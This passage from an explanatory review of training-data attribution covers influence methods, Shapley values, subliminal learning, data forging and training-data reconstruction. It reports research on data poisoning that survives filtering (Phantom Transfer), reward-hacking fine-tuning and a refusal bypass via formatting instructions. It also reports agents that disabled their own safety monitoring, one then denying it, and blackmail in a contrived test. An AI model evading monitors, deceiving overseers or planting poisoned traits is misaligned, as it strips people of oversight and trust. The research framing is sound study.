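When half a dataset is harmless, an attribution method can do well just by telling good examples from bad ones, and a classifier might do that equally well. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removed that possibility by fine-tuning models on 5,900 examples that all gave bad advice. They deleted a fifth of the data at a time and trained 12 models for each choice of what to delete, with different initial weights and data orders. The table shows how often Olmo 3 gave misaligned answers after training on bad career advice. WildGuard is a classifier for harmful text.

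| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Attribution found differences that the classifier missed among the bad examples, but removing the most influential examples lowered the rate by only five percentage points. Training on just the least influential fifth of the data could still make a model misaligned.

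Paulo and colleagues couldn't find a simple explanation for the differences. An example's loss and length were poor predictors of its effect. A language model rated the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the user's vulnerability. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. The influence scores also depended on the model. Rankings from different training runs of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but those from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, and filtering Olmo's data generally worked best with Olmo's own scores.

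Reading the examples can be much more effective when harmful ones are mixed with harmless ones. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used several methods to choose half the data to remove, and retrained the model after each removal.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
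|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier that reads activations) | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |

The judge worked best because it recognised nearly all the risky advice. Selecting by activations left more bad examples in the data than EK-FAC did, yet led to half as many misaligned answers, so the number left doesn't explain everything. This fits the finding that some bad examples matter more than others, although retraining noise could also contribute.

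This was only a check that the methods worked. When Rosser and Lee traced broad habits, such as using bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid, removing the traced examples usually had no more effect than removing random ones.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Deletion may fail even when a trace has found useful examples, because it is only one of several ways to change them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared three ways on the same examples. They wanted models to abstain, meaning to decline questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Using EK-FAC, they ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their effect on abstention and took 1,600 from each end of the ranking. The top group supposedly encouraged abstention ("helpful") and the bottom group discouraged it ("harmful"). They then retrained four models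 after each of these changes:

- **Deletion** removed the examples.
- **Upweighting** doubled their weight in the loss.
- **Rewriting** kept each prompt but replaced the response, either with a statement that the model couldn't answer or with one agreeing to help.

Deleting or upweighting the traced examples had weak, erratic effects. It didn't reliably work better than making the same changes to random examples, and it sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Larger weights or more examples didn't help. Rewriting responses worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after Luo and colleagues rewrote responses to encourage abstention.

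| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting adds 1,600 new training examples of abstaining, no matter which data is rewritten. The comparison with the random column shows that where those examples were placed made a difference.

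Rewriting is so much stronger partly because it adds a new effect as well as removing the old one. Let s be the estimated effect of an example on abstention. Deleting the example changes abstention by −s, doubling its weight changes it by +s, and rewriting changes it by s′ − s, where s′ is the effect of the new response. If the original response has an effect of −1 and the new one +5, deletion gains 1 but rewriting gains 6. Deletion removes only the example's own effect, and other examples may still have the same effect, as the remaining copies of the shop's outdated page did. Luo and colleagues confirmed part of this explanation by scoring the old and new responses at the same checkpoint, where rewriting turned the scores of the "harmful" examples from negative to positive.

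The effects also changed during training. Rewriting the "helpful" examples often caused a large early rise in abstention that then faded, while the effect of rewriting the "harmful" ones tended to build gradually. Gemma was an exception, because rewriting the "helpful" examples had the larger final effect. Perhaps the early rise faded because many "helpful" examples already taught the model to abstain, so the unmodified model eventually reached a similar level of abstention. One such example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the original response already declines to give. Measuring only at the end of training would miss much of this change.

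Selecting examples by loss or by the size of their gradients did little better than choosing at random. Examples selected with a probe for unanswerable questions worked well for discouraging abstention but poorly for encouraging it, probably because the response in many of them was already an abstention.

Rewriting the examples had side effects. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68% after Luo and colleagues rewrote the "harmful" examples. When they used the same approach to make the model refuse dangerous requests, rewriting the "helpful" examples raised its score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88 but lowered its score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, from 0.52 to 0.25.

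A successful rewrite shows that these examples are a good place to teach the model something new, but it doesn't prove that their original responses taught it the error. ROME had the same problem, since its edits could correct an answer at a layer that hadn't caused the mistake.

### Faults in released models

The experiments above mostly use faults that researchers planted or behaviours they chose in advance. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, instead traces a fault in OLMo 2 7B, a publicly released model. The model would refuse a harmful request, such as one to spread false information about a competitor, but often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

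The Allen Institute had released checkpoints from between the training stages, which showed that the fault grew sharply during direct preference optimisation (DPO), the stage that trains on pairs of accepted and rejected responses. Goodfire traced the fault to particular pairs as follows:

1. It collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and answered afterward.
2. For each prompt, it subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get a single direction.
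3. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, it subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one.
4. It ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the direction from step 2.

In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with an objectionable request and the rejected response refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the DPO stage reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability. The responses came from twenty language models, and removing the data from the four most problematic models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

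Several changes to the suspected data all reduced the fault, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible list of examples. As in Luo and colleagues' experiments, changing what the data taught worked better than deleting the data. The probe also did better overall than a gradient method and a language-model judge, though both did better than the probe when Goodfire removed the fewest pairs. Once the probe was built, using it to rank the data cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

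Outsiders could do this only because the training data is public. Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI, two research groups that use influence functions, note that the developers of most open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Llama, don't release their training data. For those models and closed ones, the public depends on the developer's account.

OpenAI's unusually detailed account of the goblins describes an investigation that didn't use gradient attribution. Users and employees noticed the habit, and usage statistics linked it to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then found the reward by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. A word search of the fine-tuning data revealed other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

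OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress that model's habit of mentioning creatures. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the personality, but that shows only the effect of no longer asking for a nerdy style. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained without the reward, so its explanation hasn't been fully tested by retraining.

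Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to a stage of training without identifying any examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned a pretrained-only version of Gemini on Gemini's usual mixture of sample responses. To the team's surprise, most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and this fine-tuning together, rather than from reinforcement learning. The team cautions that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

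More serious faults can be harder to explain. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring, and that one of them then denied it. The failures occurred during two coding tasks, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026). The methods that solved the goblin case would probably help little here. Investigators can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers and search for it in training data, but two incidents are too few to give a reliable rate to compare between models, and there is no obvious word to search for.

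## When does an error have no single source?

Even when an error comes from the training data, it can come from many examples at once. Testing those examples one at a time then gives a wrong estimate of their combined effect, and there is no neutral way to divide responsibility for the error among them.

### Causes that overlap and causes that combine

Suppose the one-weight model is trained to convergence on four examples, all with x = 1. Two have the correct label, 1, and two are mislabelled 4. The model then outputs the average label, 2.5, which is 1.5 too high.

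| Examples removed | Answer | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| One mislabelled example | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Both mislabelled examples | 1.0 | 0 |

Each mislabelled example has a leave-one-out effect of 0.5, so the two effects add up to 1.0, only two thirds of the error. The sum falls short because once one example has been removed, removing the other lowers the answer by 1.0, twice as much as the first removal did.

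The gap widens with more data. With 100 correct and 100 mislabelled examples, the answer is still 2.5, but removing one mislabelled example lowers it by only 0.0075. A hundred such effects add up to 0.75, half of the error. An engineer who tested the examples one by one would find none worth deleting, although the 100 mislabelled examples together cause the whole error. The twenty copies of the shop's outdated page are a more extreme case.

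Training examples can also do harm only in combination. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on examples of reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting the grading. Every example included a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. The researchers then diluted the data to 20% poisoned examples and 80% clean examples with an ordinary system prompt. The misalignment rate rose to 16% when the special prompt was present.

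Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the special prompt and the task always occur together, and training tends to link the bad behaviour to the task. The clean examples contain similar tasks without the bad behaviour, so adding them shifts the link to the special prompt. If the clean data alone also leaves the rate at 7%, removing either part of the mixture eliminates the whole increase of nine percentage points, and the two effects add up to 18 points, twice the real increase. Removing one cause at a time therefore underestimates the effects of causes that overlap and overestimates the effects of causes that combine to produce an error.

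### Shapley values

Shapley values are shares that always add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, proposed them in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group whose members work together. Applied to training data, the method adds examples one at a time, retrains after each addition and credits each example with the change it makes. It then averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)

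P is the set of examples that come before example i, and v is the answer of a model trained on a given set. In the four-example model, suppose the two correct examples are always present. The first mislabelled example added raises the answer from 1 to 2, and the second raises it from 2 to 2.5. Each mislabelled example comes first in half of the orders, so each gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the shares add up to 1.5. In the reward-hacking case, the poisoned and clean data would get 4.5 points each.

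Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable members must get equal shares, a member that never changes anything must get zero, and the shares for a sum of two quantities must be the sums of the separate shares. But the result depends on what counts as a member and on the starting model. If we start from an untrained model that answers 0 and let the correct examples arrive in any order too, each mislabelled example gets 1.54 and each correct one gets −0.29. If the untrained model answers 1, the shares are 1.29 and −0.54. For the shop's chatbot, counting every file separately gives each copy of the old page a twentieth of the credit, while counting distinct texts gives that page all of it.

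Computing exact Shapley values also requires training a model on every subset of the data. Four examples have 16 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sampling some of the orders in which examples can be added helps, but a single order of a million examples would still take a million rounds of training. Practical methods have to approximate further or treat the data as a few large groups.

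Even an exact share doesn't predict the result of a repair. Each mislabelled example has a share of 0.75, but deleting one lowers the answer by 0.5 and deleting both lowers it by 1.5. A share also doesn't measure blame, since the clean data in the reward-hacking case gets as large a share as the poisoned data.

Estimating the effect of removing a whole group of training examples is usually more useful for fixing a model than tracing single examples. For image generators, *GUDA* (2026) does this by briefly training the finished model further so that it behaves as if a group of images had been left out of its training data. It then measures how much worse the new model accounts for a given picture. In tests on object categories and artistic styles, it identified the most influential groups more reliably than methods that trace single examples.

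### Removing one image at a time

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how much a generated picture depends on any one unit of the training data, such as one image, all photographs of one person or all works by one artist. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps to make a picture. If the noise stays the same and one unit is missing from the training data, any change in the picture should come from the missing data.

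The counterfactual radius is the largest change that removing any single unit can cause:

CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, yᵢ)

Here y is the original picture, yᵢ is the picture without unit i, and d measures how different the two are. A small radius means the picture barely depends on any one unit.

Retraining a model for every unit would take far too long. Dai and Gifford instead built a diffusion ensemble, a generator made of separate networks that they can switch off:

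1. They give each unit a binary code, with the same number of 1s in every code.
2. They train one network for each digit of the code, using only the units with a 1 in that place.
3. To make a picture, they average the networks' predictions at every step.
4. To remove a unit, they switch off every network trained on it and start again from the same noise.

With four networks and two 1s per code, there are six possible codes. Removing the unit with code 1100 switches off the first two networks, but the unit with code 1010 still affects the picture through the third. Every other unit keeps at least one network in this way, because two different codes with the same number of 1s can't have all their 1s in the same places. In the earlier *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), by the same two researchers, most ensembles had 22 networks, enough for 705,432 codes with eleven 1s each.

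Switching off the networks removes all of a unit's influence without approximation, but it also removes part of the influence of other units, which should make the change look larger than it is. On the other hand, an average of several networks may be less sensitive to one image than a single network is. The pictures were comparable in quality to those from ordinary diffusion models, except that ensembles trained on little data produced blurrier ones.

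Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius followed an inverse power law, so each doubling of the training data shrank it by about the same proportion. The fit had an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit) when they measured the distance between pixels and 0.59 when they used OpenCLIP, a model that compares what pictures show. The radius also shrank when the unit was a person or an artist. This shrinkage is more striking because the radius is a maximum, and a larger dataset gives more chances for one removal to have a big effect.

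One image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, which could explain the whole result. To test this, they divided each set of handwritten digits into 96 units, so that removing one unit always took out about 1% of the data. The radius still shrank as the sets grew from 256 to 8,192 images.

They also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models to check whether the ensemble design was responsible for the effect. They used a set of 256 digits and a set of 1,024, training one model on each full set and one with each digit left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to ensembles, although both datasets were very small.

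A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when pixel values can vary continuously. With digits made only of black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures (about 0.4%) stayed exactly the same whichever unit was missing.

The results also cast doubt on tracing a picture to the training image it most resembles. One generated landscape, from an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, was closest to *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing everything by Jones left it largely unchanged. Dai and Gifford estimated how often such attributions are wrong:

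false attribution rate = p₁/p₂

Here p₁ is how often a picture still most resembles the same unit after that unit is removed, and p₂ is how often it does so after a random other unit is removed. Dividing by p₂ corrects for matches that change for unrelated reasons. The rate rose almost steadily with the amount of training data, for both digits and pictures of clothing.

### Does "no single source" mean "unattributable"?

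Dai and Gifford call a picture attributable if leaving some unit out of the training data would have produced a different picture. Their conclusion follows from that definition, but the picture may still have an identifiable source in the training data. In the model with 200 examples, no single removal changes the answer by more than about 0.3%, yet the mislabelled half causes the entire error. Similarly, Jones's paintings may have shaped the landscape together with hundreds of similar paintings, any of which could have taken their place.

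The researchers largely accept this. They point out that their findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups, and *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* lists not testing combined removals as a limitation. They also note that one can always attribute a picture to the whole training set, so the question is how small a group can be before removing it stops making a difference. They suspect the radius shrinks because large datasets contain the same features many times. If so, removing duplicates could make outputs easier to trace, and other kinds of models should show the same pattern. Neither prediction has much direct evidence yet.

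Dai and Gifford suggest that being unable to attribute an output to particular training data could undermine a copyright claim, which normally requires showing that the copier had access to the work. But this would be an odd rule if responsibility can be shared, because a developer could use the work of 10,000 artists and answer each artist's complaint by pointing to the other 9,999.

The experiments also have limits as evidence about commercial generators. Those may train on around a billion images, about 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble did, and some of the test pictures were only 28 pixels wide. False attributions increased at different rates for digits and clothing, so a single power law may not hold for other data. A power law also never reaches zero, so someone has to choose how small a radius counts as unattributable. And an average hides exceptions, such as the near-identical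 copies of training images that large commercial generators have produced about once in a million outputs. The source of those copies may be obvious.

### Traits carried by a whole dataset

Overlapping examples usually have something visible in common, such as a wrong label or a style of painting. In *Subliminal learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found a case with no such clue. They had a language model that preferred owls (the teacher) generate sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model (the student) on them. The student came to prefer owls too. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, apparently harmless data can also pass on misalignment, but only when teacher and student share the same base model.

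*Subliminal learning* includes a theorem that helps explain this. In a simplified version, the student starts with weights w₀ and the teacher has weights w₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For any input, their outputs differ by about ∇f·δ. If the student learns to match the teacher by minimising half the squared difference, one training step changes its weights by:

Δw = η(∇f·δ)∇f

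The dot product with δ shows how far that step goes in the teacher's direction:

Δw·δ = η(∇f·δ)² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so no input moves the student away from the teacher, whatever its topic. The calculation fails if the two models started from different weights, because the difference between them is then no longer small.

The theorem covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* found that the necessary gradient alignment was weak but persisted over many steps in a small digit classifier. In language models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that the gradients have a small but consistent component pointing toward the trait.

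Some parts of the data may still matter more than others. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues attribute subliminal learning mainly to divergence tokens, the roughly 5–18% of tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses the effect.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, got a similar result without a teacher. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on random numbers and used gradients to estimate how much each number pushed the model toward naming the elephant as its favourite animal. Training on all the numbers left the elephant's share of answers near 20%. When the training loss skipped the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants, the share rose to 80%. Skipping the 27% that pushed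 hardest toward elephants reduced the share to almost zero.

No small set of numbers was responsible. Long and Paulo also skipped one tenth of the ranking at a time, and the elephant's share rose steadily from 1% to 50% as they moved from the most to the least favourable tenth. The numbers that worked best varied between models and even between runs with different seeds or data orders. Their note is preliminary, but it suggests that ordinary data contains many small pushes in opposite directions that usually cancel out.

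### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning normally fails between different base models, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, adapted it into an attack that works between them. They instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 ordinary prompts briefly. They discarded every answer that contained a word from a list related to the target or that a language-model judge rated even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion, looked harmless.

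Students trained on these answers still picked up the preference. In one set of tests, the researchers asked each student for its favourite in some category, using 50 versions of the question. After training on answers from a Gemma-3 model instructed to favour Reagan, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 74% and Gemma-4-12B 6%. Students trained on answers from the same teacher without the instruction never named him.

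Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including giving a judge a full description of the attack, having another model paraphrase every answer, and training a classifier on known poisoned examples. None reliably stopped the attack. The classifier sorted answers into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A single answer therefore contains some trace of its origin, but too little to filter on. Removing the most suspicious answers also left many others, since every answer in the main datasets came from a biased teacher.

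An answer's effect also depends on the rest of the dataset. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so the proportion of poisoned answers mattered more than their number. Answers to open-ended prompts transferred the preference best. In a follow-up, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the researchers say they don't know what the poison consists of. Because the attack survives paraphrasing and works across model families, it probably relies partly on something other than ordinary subliminal learning.

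### Identifying the dataset

A signal too weak to detect in one document can be clear in the average of many. Suppose poisoned documents score 0.02 higher on average than clean ones on some gradient-based measure of a trait, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. A randomly chosen poisoned document would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 50.6% of the time. But if we averaged the scores of 52,000 documents of each kind, a difference of 0.02 between the averages would be more than three times its standard error.

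Gradients do seem to contain such signals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that when researchers create a teacher's trait by adding a fixed direction to its activations, the gradients of the teacher's data correlate with that direction. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the poisoned and clean Phantom Transfer datasets to test GradDiff, a method that compares gradients. GradDiff identified the planted trait without requiring prior knowledge of it. For data like this, identifying the trait may be more useful than finding the documents that produced it.

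Replacing a dataset can also help identify it as the source. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) investigated unwanted habits in Gemini 3 Flash, including doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. Both habits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not when the team used the dataset's original responses, which other models had written. The prompts were identical, so the responses must have made the difference.

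The team then looked for a smaller source. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for only those prompts produced the doubts about the year, and using Olmo's for only those prompts prevented them. Dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Apparently, the model could still learn the habit from the remaining Gemini responses, but it learned something different from Olmo's responses about dates. Rewriting had a similar effect in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

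The same pattern appeared for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play, but many other subsets also affected blackmail. Gemini's responses to 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase it. So any list of the responsible documents would have been partly arbitrary, but comparing whole sets of responses pointed clearly to the model that wrote them.

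## Can finished weights reveal which data produced them?

An outsider who finds an error in an open-weight model usually has only the weights, or at best some checkpoints as well. These limit what the training data could have been but usually don't determine it. Researchers have recovered individual images and passages of text from trained models, and can sometimes estimate the mix of data. Showing that a developer left something out is much harder and requires records made during training.

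### Different data, identical weights

Suppose we train the one-weight model on three examples with x = 1, using all three at every step. The average gradient is w minus the average label. The labels 1, 1 and 4 and the labels 2, 2 and 2 both average 2, so the two datasets produce the same gradient at every step. In the table, training starts from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Weight | Labels 1, 1, 4 | Labels 2, 2, 2 |
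|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After step 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| At convergence | 2 | 2 |
| At convergence, without the third example | 1 | 2 |

Even someone with every checkpoint couldn't tell which dataset the developer had used, but the two datasets need different repairs. If the right answer is 1, the first dataset has one bad label, and deleting it fixes the model. The second has three bad labels, and deleting only one of them leaves the model unchanged.

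Checkpoints reveal more when each step uses a single example. In the original three-example run, the last step raised the weight from 0.75 to 2.375. Anyone who knows the learning rate can work out that the gradient was −3.25, and if x = 1, the label must have been 4. But if x is unknown, an example with x = 2 and a label of 3.125 would have produced the same step.

### Data forging

Two real batches rarely have exactly the same gradient, but they can come close. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a developer could exploit this. Suppose someone asks the developer to remove their data from a model, which normally means retraining without it. The developer could instead leave the model alone and forge the training log:

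1. Find every step whose batch contained the person's data.
2. Draw many other batches that don't contain it, and compute the update each would have produced.
3. Replace the real batch in the log with the one whose update comes closest.

Large batches make forging an update easier. The average gradient of b randomly drawn examples has a variance proportional to 1/b, so two large batches from the same source have similar gradients even if they share no examples. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the forged updates produced weights within 0.0001 of the real ones, and within about 0.000001 when the batches were large. Thudi and colleagues concluded that neither the weights nor a log of checkpoints can prove that a model never used an example, so someone would have to audit the training procedure itself.

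A forged log passes inspection only if the verifier tolerates errors of that size. Some tolerance is usually necessary, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Training software often picks the fastest routine as it runs, so the order can change from one run to the next.

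Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much the weights differ when a training step is honestly repeated, and compared these differences with forging errors. When they repeated a training step of a small digit classifier, the weights differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same model of processor and about 10⁻⁷ on a different one. Forged batches in which every example was new had errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference, for every network they tried at two common levels of numerical precision. With bfloat16, a less precise format, the errors were still about 100 times the largest honest difference.

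Replacing a single example in a large batch is easier, since the other examples stay the same. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, some of these forgeries had errors no larger than the honest differences. Success depended on the model's loss on the example. If the model already fits an example well, the example's gradient is tiny, and any other example with a tiny gradient can replace it. But the forger has to replace every use of the example, including those early in training, when its gradient is usually large.

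Suliman and colleagues' reply therefore works against existing attacks if the verifier sets the right threshold, which can be difficult. Differences between processors reached 10⁻⁶ in some settings, so a verifier who sees differences of 10⁻⁸ on one processor might reject an honest developer who used another. Raising the threshold to 10⁻⁶ would protect the honest developer but also let some forgeries through.

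A forger could avoid the threshold by finding a batch with exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues proved that this is impossible for single examples in a fully connected classifier with ordinary labels. Larger batches can have infinitely many solutions, but the known methods don't guarantee valid images, whose pixel values must lie in a fixed range. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible but haven't proved it.

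Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, under certain assumptions, only a tiny fraction of possible data points can produce a gradient close to a given one. In the one-weight model, the pairs of x and y that produce exactly the given gradient form a curve, which has no area. Dixit and colleagues argue that forged data should therefore look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. This is plausible for images, but it isn't guaranteed, since three labels of 2 look less suspicious than labels of 1, 1 and 4.

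### Reconstructing training images

Some networks nevertheless contain enough information to recover part of their training data. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with networks that sort images into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Their method relies on an earlier theorem, which says that under certain conditions the weights approach a weighted sum of gradients, apart from their overall scale:

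w = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ∇f(w; xᵢ)

Here f is the network's output, and its sign gives the predicted class. The coefficients λᵢ are never negative, and they are zero for every image except those on the margin, which are the images the network classifies with the least confidence.

Confident predictions produce very small gradients, which is also why repeated facts are hard to trace in language models. With the usual loss for two classes, the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−yf), where y is the label (±1) and f is the network's output. It is therefore about 22,000 times as large for an image with yf = 10 as for one with yf = 20. If training continues after the network has classified every image correctly, the outputs keep growing and the images it classifies least confidently come to dominate the updates.

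The sum above needs only the final weights, whereas a contribution record, which also expresses the weights as a sum of gradients, needs the gradients from every training step. An attacker who has the final weights can therefore use the sum to try to reconstruct the training data. Haim and colleagues started with random images and coefficients, then adjusted both until the sum matched the weights. They tested this on a network trained on 500 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each of the network's roughly 4.1 million weights gave one equation, and the photographs contained about 1.5 million pixel values, so there were more equations than unknowns. The method recovered dozens of the photographs, slightly noisy but recognisable.

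The theorem's conditions are restrictive:

- The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies its output by a power of that constant. This excludes networks with skip connections, such as the residual stream of a transformer.
- The steps must be infinitely small.
- Training must continue long after the network has classified every example correctly. Haim and colleagues made a million passes through the data.

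The method had some success outside these conditions, with mini-batches and with a non-homogeneous network, and *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended it to more than two classes and other losses. But large language models are far from this setting. The first training stage of the smaller Olmo 3 model used about 850 tokens for every weight, so there are far too few equations to determine the whole text.

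Even when the method works, it can recover only images on the margin. Mislabelled images are hard to fit and so probably end up there, which means the method might help find wrong labels, but Haim and colleagues didn't test that. They also identified the best reconstructions by comparing about 100,000 candidates with the real training images. Someone without those images would find it harder to tell a recovered photograph from a plausible invention.

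Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that this ambiguity follows from the equations themselves. If two examples on the margin have the same label and activate the same neurons, a weighted average of the two can replace them, and the sum still matches the weights. One example can likewise be split into two. If the training data doesn't vary in every direction, some alternative datasets lie arbitrarily far from the real one.

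In practice, the attacker needs to know something about the data beforehand. Haim and colleagues relied on the known range of pixel values. When Refael and colleagues shifted all the pixel values by an amount unknown to the attacker, the reconstructions turned into blurry averages of several images, and with a larger shift they failed completely. In another test, the attacker started from points at different distances from the origin. The results all satisfied the equations about equally well, but some were much further from the training data than others.

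Merging works because the network is linear among inputs that activate the same neurons, so an average can replace the originals, just as three labels of 2 replaced 1, 1 and 4. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that what the weights of a two-layer network reveal about its training data depends on the activation function. If the network is linear, the weights determine only the sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ, and no individual example. If it squares its activations, they determine only a table of weighted products between pairs of input values. With cubes or higher powers, they almost always determine every example on the margin, provided that the network is wide enough and the examples are linearly independent and have length 1. Language models don't meet these assumptions, but the result shows that a curved activation function can remove the ambiguity about which examples produced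 the weights.

Knowing the initial weights also helps, because the attacker can then calculate how training changed them. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proved that this change is enough to recover approximate copies of the data if only the last layer was trained and the network is wide enough. The network can be narrower if the data varies in only a few directions. The paper's experiments used synthetic data and small photographs.

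### Recovering the mix of data

Knowing that a fifth of the fine-tuning data came from web forums could suggest where to look for the source of an error, even without identifying individual examples. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates such proportions from a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. It blends the two sets of weights in different ratios to imitate the missing intermediate checkpoints, extracts geometric features from the results, and converts these into a proportion for each type of data. In controlled tests, the average error was as low as 4.6 percentage points for BERT (a small, old language model) and 10.4 for GPT-2.

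Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, look for substitutes for the fine-tuning data. They use gradients to search a large public collection for documents that would move the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones. A news classifier trained on the documents they found reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real data.

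Such substitutes could help an investigator guess what kind of text caused a model's mistake. But different data can produce much the same model, as with the two sets of labels, so the substitutes aren't evidence that the developer used that text. The method can find them even when the collection it searches contains none of the true training data.

### Membership inference and extraction

Testing whether a particular example was in the training data, known as membership inference, is easier than reconstructing an unknown example. The simplest approach is to check whether the model's loss on the example is unusually low, since training lowers the loss on the examples it uses.

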